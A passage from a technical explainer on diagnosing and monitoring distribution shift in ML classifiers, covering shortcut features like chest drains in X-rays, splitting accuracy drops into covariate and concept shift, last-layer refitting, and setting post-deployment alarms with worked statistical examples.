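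| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more hesitant about the classifier, but only people who had TCAV and knew what to look for rejected it. Training point ranking also got a median rating of 3 for normal classifiers, so it didn't help people distinguish them from classifiers that relied on a shortcut.

Several later methods address this harder case. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well explanations reveal an unknown shortcut, and argues that some may be effective. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes isolate the sounds behind a classifier's decisions, describe them with audio-language models, and list the recurring concepts for people to audit. They tested this on datasets with and without planted correlations.

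SpRAy, an older approach, groups attribution maps into clusters that may correspond to different model strategies. Delzer and Bender (2026) report in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* that it performed poorly when features were complex or when very few images contradicted the shortcut. Developers also need those rare images to choose a method's settings, and validation sets often contain too few of them.

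Vitry and colleagues' search and Chen and colleagues' discovery rule also work without prior knowledge of the shortcut. But unlike Adebayo and colleagues, neither group tested whether people who had no hint would recognise a shortcut in the results.

### From a chest drain to a measured loss

Fel and colleagues found a shortcut feature in a classifier and showed how it harmed the classifier's predictions. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows clearly on X-rays. A classifier may therefore learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and miss patients who haven't been treated yet. To create this problem, Fel and colleagues used 1,152 X-rays to train a linear classifier on top of a frozen medical-image network. Half the X-rays showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither.

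They decomposed the network's activations into 12,288 features with a sparse autoencoder and kept the 120 that best separated the two classes. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, replaced the domain expert and scored each feature from 0 to 10 on whether it was a cue other than evidence of a collapsed lung, without seeing any drain labels. Of the 38 features that scored at least 8, one responded to a drain crossing the chest, and others to electrodes, printed text and the black border of the image.

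To check that these features captured the drain, Fel and colleagues used them to rank 600 other X-rays and compared the highest-ranked with the lowest-ranked. The comparisons gave eight directions in the network's 768-dimensional representation. The direction they got from drain labels lay almost entirely within the span of those eight, with a projected length of 0.983 out of 1. Eight random directions would typically give about 0.10.

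They then broke the link, using test patients with all four combinations of lung and drain. The classifier's accuracy on the worst group was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same kind of classifier trained on balanced data. The shortcut therefore cost about 23 points. In several versions of the experiment, penalising dependence on the eight directions during training raised the worst-group accuracy to 56% or more, which supports the conclusion that they contained the shortcut. (Refitting the output layer is another way to remove one.)

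The discovery depended partly on drain labels, which Fel and colleagues used to balance the 600 X-rays and to choose settings on the validation set. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because each test group had only 25 patients, which gives a Hoeffding margin of 27 points. A worst-group figure also doesn't show which group is worst. A hospital that plans to use the classifier on admission should check its accuracy on patients with a collapsed lung and no drain.

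## Separating covariate shift from concept shift with a few labels

A hospital that wants to check its classifier on patients with a collapsed lung and no drain needs confirmed diagnoses for some of them. Detecting a concept shift also requires labels, because unlabelled data can't reveal one. Each diagnosis takes a specialist's time, so it helps to work out beforehand how many are needed.

### How many labels are enough

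If a model's target accuracy is a, then n randomly chosen target labels measure it with a 95% margin of about

1.96 · √(a(1 − a) / n)

At 90% accuracy, the margin is about 6 points with 100 labels and 2 points with 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality gives 13.6 and 4.3 points, because it has to hold for every accuracy, including 50%, where the results vary most. (The formula above is an approximation, and a poor one when there are few labels or the accuracy is close to 100%.)

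Detecting a fall takes slightly more. Suppose the clinic knows the source accuracy a₀ precisely and wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to a₁, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. It needs about

n = [(1.96 √(a₀(1 − a₀)) + 0.84 √(a₁(1 − a₁))) / (a₀ − a₁)]²

In the two-group example, accuracy falls from 90% to 69.1% when the group mix and the labelling both change, and about 22 labels are enough to detect the fall. When only the labelling changes, accuracy falls to 87.6%, and detecting that takes about 1,300 labels. But the flipped labels are all in group B, where accuracy falls from 70% to 58%, so about 120 labels from that group would be enough. An engineer who can guess where the relation between inputs and labels might have changed can therefore avoid collecting most of those labels.

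The labelled inputs have to be a random sample, either of the whole target or of the chosen group. Clinics tend to have confirmed diagnoses for the lesions that looked suspicious enough to biopsy, and accuracy on those is a poor guide to accuracy on the rest. The clinic should draw the sample of photographs first and then obtain a diagnosis for every one.

### Why the split depends on the order

Once the labels show a drop, the next step is to divide it between the changed inputs and the changed relation of labels to inputs. The two-group example has four accuracies:

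| | Source labelling | Target labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Source mix | 90% | 87.6% |
| Target mix | 77.5% | 69.1% |

The 20.9-point drop can be divided between the inputs and the labelling in two valid ways, depending on which is changed first. If the inputs are changed first, they account for 12.5 points and the labelling for 8.4. If the labelling is changed first, the inputs account for 18.5 points and the labelling for 2.4.

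The two answers differ by 6 points because group B's share rises by 50 percentage points while accuracy on it falls by 12, and 0.5 × 12 = 6. That loss occurs only when both changes happen, and it is added to the effect of whichever change is counted second.

*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) uses the first order to explain a fall in a credit scorecard's KS statistic, which measures how well the scorecard separates people who default from people who don't. The framework tests for changes in the composition of the applicants, then for covariate shift, and attributes the rest of the fall to concept drift. In the two-group example, this would give concept shift the larger figure, 8.4 points. The remainder also includes any errors from the earlier steps, so if the engineer underestimates the covariate part, the missing points are counted as concept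 drift.

Averaging the two orders attributes 15.5 points to the inputs and 5.4 to the labelling. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, and it is fair but only a convention.

Few labels also make the split imprecise. With 100 target labels, the measured 69.1% has a margin of error of 9 points, so the 8.4 points attributed to concept shift could be sampling error.

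### Comparing the labels on a shared set of inputs

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing an order by comparing the two labellings on inputs that are common in both distributions. They define a shared distribution

c(x) ∝ pₛ(x) pₜ(x) / (pₛ(x) + pₜ(x))

which is large only where pₛ(x) and pₜ(x) are both large. Let rₛ(x) be the model's average error on input x under the source's relation of labels to inputs, and rₜ(x) the same under the target's. The increase in error is then the sum of three terms:

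- E_c[rₛ] − Eₛ[rₛ], the cost of moving from source inputs to shared inputs. It is large if the target has more of the inputs that were already hard.
- E_c[rₜ − rₛ], the cost of the changed relation, measured on the shared inputs.
- Eₜ[rₜ] − E_c[rₜ], the cost of moving from shared inputs to target inputs. It is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source.

In the two-group example, the shared distribution is 58% group A and 42% group B. On that mix, the model is 84.6% accurate with the source labelling and 79.6% accurate with the target labelling. The three terms are therefore 5.4, 5.0 and 10.5 points. The first and third are due to the inputs and total 15.9 points, while the second is due to the labelling.

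Nobody has a sample from the shared distribution, so the method, called DISDE, builds one by reweighting:

1. Train a domain classifier to estimate d(x), the probability that an input came from the target. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, weight each source example by d(x) and each target example by 1 − d(x). (Unequal numbers need a correction.)
2. Measure the model's ordinary error on labelled source data and on labelled target data.
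3. Measure both errors again with the weights.
4. Subtract neighbouring figures to get the three terms, and repeat the calculation on resampled data to get their standard errors.

These weights never exceed 1, whereas importance weights have no upper limit.

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on census data, where a model predicts whether a person has a job, and on satellite images. The table gives the terms in percentage points. The bootstrap standard errors of these terms were at most 1.2 points.

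| Shift | Harder familiar inputs | Changed relation | Rare or new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education hidden | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| People up to 25 to all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Too many people up to 25 to all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, domain-adversarial training | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

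In the first case, the model was deliberately trained without data on education. Education affects employment, and Marylanders tend to have more of it, so people with the same recorded features had different employment outcomes in the two states. DISDE correctly attributed most of the drop in accuracy to the changed relation between those features and employment. Adding education and retraining on West Virginia data alone raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.

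For the model trained only on people up to 25, adding data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were overrepresented in the training data but not the only group, reweighting the existing examples raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. DISDE's guidance is less clear in the second case, because the term for rare inputs is the largest, which would normally suggest collecting more data. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

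### The same split inside the network

For the satellite images, Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to the network's representation instead of the raw input. They compared a network trained in the ordinary way with one given domain-adversarial training, and both lost about 7 points on the same images. DISDE attributes the first network's whole drop to changes in which representations occur, but three quarters of the second's to a changed relation between representation and label. Domain-adversarial training had made source and target representations hard to tell apart, as intended, but the same representation now corresponded to different kinds of land use in the two datasets.

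A concept shift found this way therefore doesn't mean that experts would now label the same image differently.

### When source and target barely overlap

DISDE is invalid if the source and target share no inputs, and it becomes unreliable well before that point. If the source is 99% group A and the target is 99% group B, the shared distribution is half A and half B. With 1,000 source examples, the ten from group B carry half the weight, and the effective sample size is about 40.

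A small overlap also narrows what the middle term measures. The −0.01 shows that the relation didn't change for people up to 25, but the source has no older people to compare with, so we can't tell whether it changed for them. The third term uses the target's labels, so if the relation is different among older people, that difference counts as an effect of new inputs.

This problem is worse for images, because a domain classifier can often tell almost perfectly which of two cameras took an image. An engineer should report the effective sample size with the three terms, and treat a small concept term as reassuring only for the inputs it covers.

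### How often the relation changes in tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), used DISDE to find out which kind of shift causes most of the performance drop in practice. Their testbed, WhyShift, has five datasets from US census and traffic records. They tested 169 pairs of source and target, mostly different states or cities. Among pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, concept shift caused more than half of the drop in 87.2% and more than 60% of it in 70.2%.

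The direction of the result is clear, but the exact percentages are less certain. The paper's introduction gives 80% instead of 87.2%, and neither 87.2% nor 70.2% corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 169, so they may refer to a smaller set. The table shows the seven settings that Liu and colleagues examined most closely. The last column is the R² between source and target accuracy across 22 algorithms with 200 configurations each.

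| Task and shift | Drop in points | Share due to changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
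| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Source accuracy predicted target accuracy well only in the two settings dominated by covariate shift, and Liu and colleagues created one of those artificially by changing the mix of ages within California. Among the other five, a larger share of concept shift didn't mean a weaker fit. The taxi data have both the largest share and the highest R².

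Liu and colleagues suspect that concept shift in tabular data comes from missing variables, such as local economic conditions that census forms don't record, and they expect it to be rarer in images and text. So a lender whose model's performance drops should suspect concept shift first, while a clinic that uses retinal photographs should first check whether its camera or patient population has changed.

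They also developed a way to locate the change. The method fits one model to the source labels and another to the target labels, both weighted towards the shared distribution, and then trains a small decision tree to predict where the two models disagree. In a comparison of California and Puerto Rico, the tree identified college-educated people in business and education jobs, so a lender should collect their labels first.

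Wang, Liu and colleagues expanded the study in an August 2025 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, to cover eight datasets, 172 pairs of distributions and 45 methods. Concept shift was still the most common kind of shift. Algorithms designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones, and implementation details, such as the type of model the algorithm uses, mattered more than the settings for how much shift it guards against.

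*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for the subgroups and variables behind a drop in performance. It first tests whether any subgroup had a large change in performance, separately for covariate shift and for changes in the outcome. It then tests whether a shift in only a few variables could explain the change, and flags those variables if the data don't rule out that explanation. With few labels, the data can rule out very little, so a flag only suggests where to look.

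*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) tries to repair a model's predictions by adding a correction that depends on a few variables. In one case, a correction using six variables recovered all of the lost performance, whereas reweighting for covariate or label shift recovered at most 15% across the real datasets. The paper concludes that neither shift alone can explain the drops. That may be right, but the paper also suggests that reweighting failed because the samples were too small. If so, its failure doesn't rule out either shift as the cause.

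### Refitting only the output layer

An engineer can cheaply replace a network's output layer and leave the rest alone. This tests whether the representation still contains what the new labels require:

1. Freeze the network and compute its representations of the labelled target inputs.
2. Set some of the labels aside. Fit a new output layer to the others, with a penalty on large weights.
3. Compare the old and new output layers on the labels set aside.
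4. Repeat the procedure with the same number of source labels and test on source data. Accuracy lost there is the price of a small sample, not an effect of the shift.

If accuracy recovers, the information was present and the old output layer used it badly. If it doesn't, the network may have lost the information before the last layer, or the labels may be noisy. (A third possibility is that there were too few labels to find the right weights, which is what step 4 checks.)

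The test needs more labels than an accuracy estimate does. In a two-class ResNet-50, the new layer has 2,048 weights for telling the classes apart and can fit almost any labels on 100 photographs, even random ones, so its accuracy on the photographs used for fitting is uninformative. If the new layer corrects 25 of the old layer's mistakes on 100 other photographs and makes 5 new ones, the gain is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

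Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tried this on four datasets with known shortcuts. They trained each network normally, then refitted its output layer on validation data in which every combination of label and shortcut was equally common. The table gives accuracies in percent. Group DRO, shown for comparison, trains the whole network with extra weight on whichever group it performs worst on.

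| Dataset and shortcut | Worst group, before | Worst group, refitted | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, before | Average, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA, gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI, negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments, group mentioned | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

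(MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words like "never" are more common in the contradictions.)

Refitting did about as well as Group DRO on three of the datasets, so most of the failure on those datasets came from the output layer. Average accuracy fell because Kirichenko and colleagues computed it for the training mix, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer.

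They also trained a network on Waterbirds photographs in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The first network had therefore learned to represent the birds quite well, possibly because it was pretrained on ImageNet.

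Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked the same question about entirely new domains. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on several source domains, froze it, and fitted a new output layer using labels from both the source and target domains. Accuracy on other images from the target was about 10 to 15% higher than the best existing methods achieved without target labels. It was usually close to that of a network trained end to end on all the domains, including the target, though the gap reached about 5% on a few.

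If a representation with enough dimensions can support almost any task, as it might, a successful refit would be weak evidence of what the network had learned. Rosenfeld and colleagues checked for this by refitting on the pretrained network without fine-tuning it on the source domains, which did not ensure good performance.

In a less reassuring control, Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half, which determined the label. They trained small networks from scratch on the top halves alone, then refitted the output layer to classify the bottom halves. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5% for telling 7 from 9 and 92.1% for coats and dresses, but only 61.4% for cars and trucks. So on easy tasks, a refit can succeed with features that the network learned for something else. This is a problem for anyone using the refit to explain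 the original training, though not for a clinic that only wants a working classifier.

### When refitting fails

Even if refitting a classifier on the last layer's features fails, earlier layers may still contain the information. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes lose key attributes in their later layers, and that fitting a classifier to selected features from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. For vision transformers under a strong shift, Odonnat and colleagues' results suggest trying the activations inside the feedforward blocks; under a weak shift, the normalised output of the attention module did best. Trying more layers raises the chance of finding an improvement by luck, so the final comparison needs labels that were not used to choose the layer.

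If no layer helps, the labels may be the problem. For example, the random flips in group B limit any refit to 70% accuracy there.

Labelling the same inputs twice helps identify the cause. If two specialists each flip 30% of the labels independently, they will agree on only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the cases. If the flips come from a variable that the specialists can see but that isn't among the model's inputs, the specialists will agree almost every time. Better labelling fixes independent flips, but a missing variable has to be added to the model's inputs, as Cai and colleagues did with education.

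### Recovery without a concept shift

Refitting a model on new labels can fix it even after a pure covariate shift, as in the example of the gulls and thrushes, so a successful refit doesn't prove concept shift.

Suppose a person can identify every bird, but the network's representation contains only two readings, one for the background and one for the bird. The bird reading is right on 85% of photographs in both the source and the target, and its errors are independent of the background. In the source, the background matches the species 95% of the time, so the best output layer uses the background reading whenever the two conflict. In the target, the background matches only 60% of the time, so that layer's accuracy falls to 60%. An output layer refitted on target labels uses the bird reading instead and gets 85%.

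The refit recovers 25 of the 35 lost points, yet every photograph would still get the same label as before. The shift changed p(y|z), the relation between the representation and the label, as in the earlier version of this example.

Refitting the output layer on reweighted source data can separate covariate shift from concept shift. If the weights are computed from the whole photograph, the refitted layer follows the bird, as it does when refitted with target labels. Weights computed from the representation z won't work, because they leave the source's p(y|z) unchanged. If refitting with the whole-photograph weights recovers as much accuracy as refitting with target labels, covariate shift is a sufficient explanation. If only target labels help, concept shift becomes more likely, but poor weights or inputs missing from the source could also be responsible.

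In their main experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues changed the mix of groups but not the labelling, so the 18 points recovered on Waterbirds and the 41 on CelebA required no concept shift in the inputs.

When people assign labels by looking at the input, relabeling old inputs is a more direct test for concept shift. The new hospital's specialists can diagnose a random sample of the vendor's old photographs without seeing the original diagnoses. If they disagree with those diagnoses much more often than the original specialists disagreed with one another, the two groups use different criteria. With 200 photographs and 90% agreement, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. A lender can't run this test, because nobody can observe whether a Californian borrower would have repaid in Puerto Rico.

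### Checking for label shift

Label shift is worth checking for separately because it is the easiest shift to correct. In the X-ray example, the unlabelled images were consistent with 61% of the new patients having pneumonia under covariate shift, or 80% under label shift. Labelling 200 randomly chosen patients as sick or healthy would estimate the true rate with a margin of error of less than 7 percentage points, which would normally rule out at least one of these explanations. The same labels can be used to check whether shadows still appear on 90% of sick patients' X-rays and 30% of healthy patients' X-rays, as label shift requires.

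If they do, the hospital can correct the model's probabilities without retraining. The odds of pneumonia in the population rose from 1:1 to 4:1, so the hospital should multiply every patient's odds by four. A shadow then means pneumonia 92% of the time instead of 75%, and a clear image means pneumonia 36% of the time instead of 12.5%. Moreo describes an older method that makes this correction without target labels, by alternately updating the class frequencies and the individual probabilities until they stop changing. This method depends on the label-shift assumption, which the hospital can test with the 200 labels.

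The table matches patterns of results to their likely causes. Real shifts often combine several causes, so a hospital's results may fit more than one row.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy is within the margin of source accuracy | No shift large enough to detect, or changes that cancel out | Keep the model and check groups that matter separately |
| Reweighted source accuracy predicts the drop | Covariate shift towards inputs that were already hard | Retrain on reweighted source data |
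| Most of the errors fall on inputs that were rare or absent in the source | Covariate shift beyond the source data | Label more of those inputs and retrain |
| Class frequencies differ, but error rates within each class are the same | Label shift | Correct the output probabilities |
| Refitting on reweighted source data works as well as refitting on target labels | The output layer relied on a shortcut | Refit it on data that break the link between shortcut and label |
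| Only refitting on target labels works, and specialists relabel old inputs differently | Concept shift in the labelling criteria | Keep the refitted layer and update the old labels |
| Refitting the last layer fails, but an earlier layer or full retraining works | The network discarded the information | Use the earlier layer or retrain the network |
| Nothing works, and repeated labels disagree | Noisy labels | Improve the labelling before judging the model |
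| Nothing works, but repeated labels agree | The input lacks a variable that now matters | Record the variable and retrain |

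## Setting an alarm after deployment

To use the table above, a hospital must first notice that its classifier's accuracy may have changed. An alarm computes a score on each new batch of inputs and compares it with a threshold. Even a score that tracks accuracy well makes a poor alarm if the threshold or the batch size is wrong.

### From a score to a decision

An engineer has five things to settle before switching the alarm on:

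1. Fix the largest loss the hospital will accept, such as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. If missed cancers matter most, the limit should be on sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the classifier identifies.
2. Choose a score that has tracked this loss under similar shifts. In tests of a pathology model, *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that changes in the inputs didn't always reduce performance, and that an indicator based on confidence followed the losses more directly.
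3. Calibrate the threshold on batches whose condition is known.
4. Choose how many inputs to pool in a batch.
5. Decide what an alarm triggers.

Setting a threshold to limit false alarms requires only batches without a shift. If a new unshifted batch is exchangeable with k earlier ones, it has the highest score with probability 1/(k + 1). Setting the threshold at the highest of 19 past scores therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, while with five past scores the rate can't be lower than about 17%. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which monitors robots for failures, had only five calibration runs on real hardware. These were too few for a 10% false-alarm rate, so the alarm targeted 50%.

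The calibration batches should be whole days or weeks from the hospital, because random samples of source photographs vary less than real days do and make the threshold too strict. They should also be the same size as the batches the alarm will check. Larger batches are less noisy but slower to collect. If the model's confidence varies across patients with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, its average has a standard error of 2.1 points over 50 patients and 0.5 points over 800. A hospital that sees 40 patients a day would need 20 days to collect the larger batch.

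The response to an alarm should depend on how often alarms are correct. Suppose a harmful shift affects 1% of batches, and the alarm goes off on 80% of those and 5% of the others. Then only 0.8 / (0.8 + 4.95) ≈ 14% of alarms occur on batches with a harmful shift. Withdrawing the classifier after every alarm would make little sense, but a hospital might have a specialist diagnose 100 randomly chosen patients to check the classifier's predictions.

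### A threshold from corrupted images

Unshifted batches don't show how much accuracy a given score corresponds to. For that, the engineer needs shifted data with known accuracy, and *Inside-Out* simulates some for the Circuit Shift Score (CSS), the distance between a network's source and target circuits. Its corruption set contains nine stylistic changes, such as cartoon and embossing filters, and six kinds of noise, blur and weather at five strengths each, which makes 39 versions. According to an online summary of *Inside-Out*, the calibration then works as follows:

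1. Choose the lowest acceptable accuracy.
2. Measure the network's accuracy and CSS on every corrupted version.
3. Find the version whose accuracy is closest to the limit, and use its CSS as the threshold.
4. Raise an alarm when the circuit from a new batch lies further from the source circuit than that.

The threshold is fragile because it depends on the one version whose accuracy is nearest the limit. Suppose the limit is 85%, and a blurred version has an accuracy of 85.2% and a distance of 0.20, while a snowy version has an accuracy of 84.7% and a distance of 0.31. The threshold would be 0.20, but a slightly different sample of images could have made it 0.31. Fitting a curve through all 39 versions would give a steadier threshold.

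In the same summary, the alarm's F1 score is about 45% above the best baseline's when the accuracy limit is between 0.8 and 0.9. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught.) It's hard to tell from this how good the alarm is. The 45% could be a difference between scores rather than a ratio, since the 34.1% improvement in the abstract of *Inside-Out* matches the difference between two average scores, 0.811 and 0.470. F1 also ignores the batches on which the alarm correctly stays off, so a hospital can't calculate a false-alarm rate from it.

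### Why the threshold may not transfer

Filters and noise change the texture and colour of an image, but a new hospital also has different patients, and a new year may bring different diseases. The same CSS could therefore correspond to a different loss of accuracy in each case. The summary of *Inside-Out* describes circuits that changed across many layers on satellite images but mainly in the deep layers on tissue slides. It reports that the R² between CSS and accuracy was 0.95 on the ImageNet sets, nearly all of which are corruptions, and 0.52 on the tissue slides. The best baseline reached only 0.04 on the slides, but CSS still left about half of the variation in accuracy unexplained, which makes a reliable threshold hard to set.

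Thresholds can fail to transfer even from one strength of image corruption to another. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) tests a monitor for a system that outlines objects in surgical video. With one threshold for all strengths, the monitor raised false alarms on 8.0% of correctly outlined frames at the mildest level, 40.4% at the third and 8.9% at the fifth. A threshold calibrated to miss 10% of failures overall missed 50.5% of those at the mildest level. Separate thresholds brought the miss rate near 10% at every level, but raised false alarms at the mildest level from 12.8% to 58.7%. To pick the right threshold, a hospital would also have to know how badly its images were degraded.

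Setting the threshold as a multiple of normal variation can also miss drift. *KAISEN* (2026) tried 4, 6 and 8 standard deviations on 48 simulated runs of drift in clinical risk models, and none of the three detected the drift in every run. Noisier data raised the threshold just where the drift was hardest to see. The paper recommends no default and advises fixing a false-alarm rate in advance, calibrating it on data from the population where the model is in use, and recalibrating when that population changes.

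Recalibrating an alarm can make it miss failures if the update includes data from failures. In robot simulations, *Streaming Failure Forecasting* updated its threshold only after successful episodes and kept the false alarm rate between 8.2% and 8.9%, except under compound drift, where it reached 19% to 37%. A rival monitor with fixed thresholds had false alarm rates from 8.2% to 23.2%. When the researchers updated the threshold after every episode on one set of tasks, the share of failing episodes that the monitor flagged fell from 94.1% to 29.4%, because failures were now included in the data that defined normal behavior. A hospital would need diagnoses to know which batches to leave out of the update, whereas a robot's success is soon visible.

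### The suitability filter

With an ordinary alarm, a small batch tends to look safe because it can't provide strong evidence of harm. Pouget and colleagues' suitability filter reverses the burden of proof. Its starting hypothesis is that target accuracy is worse than source accuracy by more than a margin m, and it returns "suitable" only if the data reject this. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive". The filter has four steps:

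1. On labelled source examples kept separate from the test set, compute twelve measures of the model's output, including its confidence and the gap between its two highest scores.
2. Fit a logistic regression that converts these measures into the probability that the model's answer is right.
3. Average this probability over the source test set and over the unlabelled target inputs, to get μₛ and μₜ.
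4. Compute the statistic below, where σ² is the variance of the probabilities and n the number of inputs. At the 5% level, return "suitable" if t is above about 1.65.

t = (μₜ + m − μₛ) / √(σₛ²/nₛ + σₜ²/nₜ)

For example, let μₛ be 0.90, μₜ 0.88, m 0.05 and both standard deviations 0.15, with 1,000 source examples. With 200 target inputs, t is 2.6 and the model passes. With 50, t is 1.4 and the result is inconclusive, although the estimated accuracy is the same.

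The filter accepts any signal that an engineer can compute for a single input, so a Mahalanobis distance or the stability of the layers' answers could join the twelve output measures. Adding them wouldn't remove the main assumption, which is that the estimated probabilities average out to the true accuracy on the target as well as on the source. Pouget and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible without knowing the size of the errors in these averages. They suggest estimating it from a small labelled target sample and adjusting the margin:

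m′ = m + Δₛ − Δₜ

Here Δ is the average estimated probability minus the measured accuracy. If the estimate is correct on the source but 4 points too high on the target, a margin of 5 points shrinks to 1. But 100 labels give the accuracy only to within about 6 points, so the uncertainty in the correction can be larger than the margin.

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on satellite images, online comments and microscope images of cells, with m = 0 and no correction. On satellite images, it never returned "suitable" when accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, and it returned "suitable" more than 80% of the time when accuracy had risen by more than 3 points. Average false positive rates across the three datasets were between 0% and 3.1%, below the 5% target.

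These are good results for natural shifts, but the evidence is narrower than nearly 29,000 satellite experiments might suggest. The experiments use 46 target sets and three trained networks, and otherwise differ only in how the researchers split the source data. A hospital would also want a margin m above zero, since with m = 0 and accurate probabilities, a model whose accuracy hasn't changed passes only about 5% of the time. Pouget and colleagues restrict the filter to covariate shift and average accuracy, and warn that it doesn't cover uses where every answer has to be safe.

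### Estimating more than accuracy in medical imaging

Average accuracy can hide important failures when few patients have a disease. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that estimates accuracy, sensitivity, precision and other measures from unlabelled images. It calibrates confidence separately for each class and combines several confidence scores.

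Calibrating each class separately helps in the following example. Suppose a skin classifier labels 90% of source photographs "harmless", with an average confidence of 99% and an accuracy of 95%. It labels the other 10% "melanoma", with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 80%. Overall, average confidence is 96.1% and accuracy is 93.5%, so a single correction subtracts 2.6 points. At a new clinic, the classifier labels 40% of photographs "melanoma", but each label's accuracy and average confidence stay the same. True accuracy is now 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 = 89%. Average confidence is 87.4%, so the single correction gives an estimate of 84.8%, while correcting each class by its own error gives exactly 89%.

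In this example, accuracy falls by 4.5 points while sensitivity rises from 64% to 91%. An alarm on accuracy would therefore go off at a clinic where the classifier labels a much smaller share of melanomas "harmless" than before.

Li and colleagues tested MOVAL in 6,572 settings across six tasks, from classifying natural and medical images to segmenting structures in two- and three-dimensional scans. They report that it reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification and by more than half on segmentation, compared with the best earlier methods. Those earlier methods failed most clearly on rare classes. On a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes, calibrating all classes together gave large errors for the smallest ones.

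A percentage reduction in error doesn't show whether an estimate is accurate enough for an alarm. Reducing the error from 10 points to 5.7 and reducing it from 2 points to about 1.1 are both 43% reductions, but only the second would suit a hospital with a limit of 5 points. MOVAL also learns its corrections from source labels, and Li and colleagues mainly consider acquisition shifts, such as a change of scanner. The corrections in the skin example were exact only because each kind of answer stayed as reliable as before.

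### How false alarms accumulate

Daily tests multiply false alarms just as tests on several layers do. If the hospital runs a test at the 5% level every day for 100 days with no shift, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

If daily tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the first false alarm comes after 20 days on average. Daily tests that reuse one source sample aren't quite independent, because an unusual source sample can make every day look shifted. False alarms then arrive in runs, which are easily mistaken for confirmation of a real shift.

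Dividing the 5% by the number of tests, the remedy for several layers, has a price here. Each day's score must lie 3.3 standard errors above normal instead of 1.6, so the alarm misses more real shifts, and the hospital has to fix the number of days in advance. (For the suitability filter, Pouget and colleagues suggest such corrections, or methods from clinical trials that analyse the data at several planned points.)

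A sequential test lets the hospital look as often as it likes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use confidence sequences, which are intervals that contain the true error rate at every moment simultaneously with, say, 95% probability. A simple version spends the permitted chance of error δ in shrinking portions, 6δ/(π²t²) on the t-th label, which add up to δ however long the monitoring lasts. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin below the running error rate of

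√(ln(π²t² / (6δ)) / (2t))

The alarm goes off when the running error rate minus this margin exceeds the highest plausible source error plus a tolerance. The tolerance makes this a test for harmful shift, because a shift that doesn't change the error rate doesn't affect the test. Labels can arrive late or in batches, as confirmed diagnoses do, but this delays the alarm.

With 10,000 source examples and 10% error, the highest plausible source error is 11.4% (δ = 0.025), so a tolerance of 5 points sets the alarm limit at 16.4%. In the two-group example, changing both the mix and the labelling raises the error rate to 30.9%. If the error rate is that high from the start, the alarm typically goes off after about 380 labels. If the shift begins after 1,000 normal labels, the alarm takes about 1,500 more labels, because the running average still includes the earlier results. Tighter intervals shorten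 the wait. The hospital can also restart the average every month, as long as the total false-alarm probability across all months stays within one limit.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

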